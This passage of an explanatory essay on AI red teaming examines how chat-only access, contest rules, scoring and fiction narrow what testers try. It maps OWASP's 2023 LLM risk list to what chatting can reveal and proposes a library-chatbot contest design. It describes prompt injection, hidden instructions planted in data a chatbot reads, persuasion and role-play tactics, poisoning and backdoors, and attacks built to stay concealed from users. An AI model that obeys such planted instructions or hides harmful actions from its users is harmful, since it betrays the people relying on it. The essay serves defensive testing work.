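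No people took part as attackers, either. A person with the same instructions might get bored and try something else, or try an idea remembered from a film. The study shows that instructions can change the results of an automated search even when the attacker and target stay the same. Testers may therefore miss a weakness because nobody asked them to look for it, rather than because fiction shaped what they tried.

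### What a chat window can reach

Access limits what testers can find even more directly than imagination does. At DEF CON in 2023, each volunteer had 50 minutes at a laptop and earned points for getting chatbots to misbehave, but had no way to tamper with a model's training data.

Singh and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public red-teaming events. They found that most exercises give a group access to a finished system, invite them to provoke bad behaviour and then analyse the results. Participants nearly always provoke it by typing prompts or having a program generate them. People who had worked on red teams in other fields often objected to calling this red teaming, because they had previously examined whole organisations as well as technical systems.

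A prompt can show that an email assistant obeys a hidden instruction, but not that nobody at the company is responsible for fixing the problem. Singh and colleagues point to the Challenger space shuttle disaster and the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, where routine practices inside organisations contributed to the failure. They also object that the public can test systems only after companies have built them and has little say in what gets built.

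Security specialists had written longer lists of weaknesses well before these events. In October 2020 Microsoft and the research organisation MITRE, with 11 partners, released ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In August 2023 OWASP, a non-profit best known for ranking the security risks of websites, published a top ten for applications that use language models. The table shows what a tester could find in each OWASP category using only a chat window.

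| OWASP's 2023 category | What a tester could find by chatting |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Direct injection, and indirect injection if the chatbot will open a page or file the tester controls |
| Insecure output handling, where other software trusts what the model writes | Some cases, if the tester can see what the other software does |
| Training data poisoning | Very little without knowing the trigger |
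| Model denial of service | Questions that make the model reason at great length |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | Almost nothing, because the tester can't see where the components came from |
| Sensitive information disclosure | A good deal, if the model will repeat what it shouldn't |
| Insecure plugin design | Some flaws, if the chatbot has plugins |
| Excessive agency, where a model can do more than it needs to | Some cases, if the chatbot can take actions |
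| Overreliance | False answers, but not whether anyone acts on them |
| Model theft | Signs that someone could imitate the model by asking many questions, but not whether its files are secure |

Chatting with a model is a reasonable way to look for direct injection, disclosed secrets and some overlong reasoning, but a poor way to look for poisoning, an untrustworthy supplier or a stolen model. Whether it works for the other categories depends on what the company has connected to the chatbot. A tester who uses the company's finished assistant, with its email and calendar, can find more problems than a tester who has only the underlying model.

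Within a year of ChatGPT's release, OWASP ranked prompt injection first and poisoning third on its list, which weakens the charge that professionals overlooked these weaknesses because of films. Teams that tested only conversations after that did so despite a prominent reminder to test other things.

System cards, the reports that developers publish about a model's risks and tests, have also moved beyond conversation. In 2025, the cards for OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 both covered prompt injection. But developers choose what to include in these reports, and testing a model before its release can't find a backdoor that somebody later adds to a downloaded copy.

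A weakness can appear on a list and still go untested. The best evidence here of such a gap is Singh and colleagues' finding that prompting dominates, though the field has since moved towards agents. Feffer and colleagues' review of 228 exercises and methods can't show whether the gap exists, because it excluded work on conventional cybersecurity and methods that used neither prompts nor further training. It would have missed a team that had spent a year checking suppliers.

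Simple conversations are also still worth testing, because they cost almost nothing and anyone with access to a public chatbot can try them. Suppose a shop's chatbot can promise refunds. Many customers will argue with it or claim to be the manager, while very few could poison its training data. The shop should test these tactics first and often, even if poisoning would do more damage. Franco's tests on Fable 5.1 also showed that persuasion still works on some recent models.

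The order would be different for the email assistant, because strangers can reach it only by sending messages. A sensible team therefore decides what to test first based on who can reach the system and what they would gain, not on whether an attack looks like a scene from *Star Trek*.

### Films, access, rules and points

Fiction, limited access, contest rules and scoring can each lead red teams to the same narrow set of attacks. Suppose a library holds a contest to test its chatbot, which must never reveal the ending of a detective novel. Contestants have an hour and a chat window, and they earn a point for each ending they obtain. Nearly all of them argue with the chatbot or ask it to play a character. The contest gave them few other options, so their tactics are little evidence that films influenced them.

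The organisers could separate these causes by changing one thing at a time:

- **Access:** They let some contestants edit the library's catalogue, which the chatbot reads. If those contestants start hiding instructions in book descriptions, the chat window had been holding them back.
- **Rules:** They give some contestants two weeks instead of an hour. An attack that takes days to prepare might then appear for the first time.
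- **Scoring:** They pay for each new kind of weakness instead of each ending. Contestants would then have little reason to repeat a trick that works.
- **Fiction:** They show some contestants a film in which a hero talks a computer into surrender and leave everything else the same. Any difference in what those contestants try would be evidence of the film's influence.

The prompt injection competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed comes closest to the first of these changes. Its attackers couldn't chat with the agent, yet about half of their attempts still argued for the harmful action. The competition had no comparable group that could chat with the agent, so we can't tell how much the lack of chat changed the attackers' methods.

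Scoring in the same competition gave people a reason to work on concealment, because an attack usually counted only if the user saw no sign of it. In the library's contest, an attack that secretly changed the chatbot's recommendations would earn nothing, because no ending would appear on the screen. Someone who discovered such an attack might tell the organisers anyway, but with only an hour to compete, they would probably go back to trying to make the chatbot reveal an ending.
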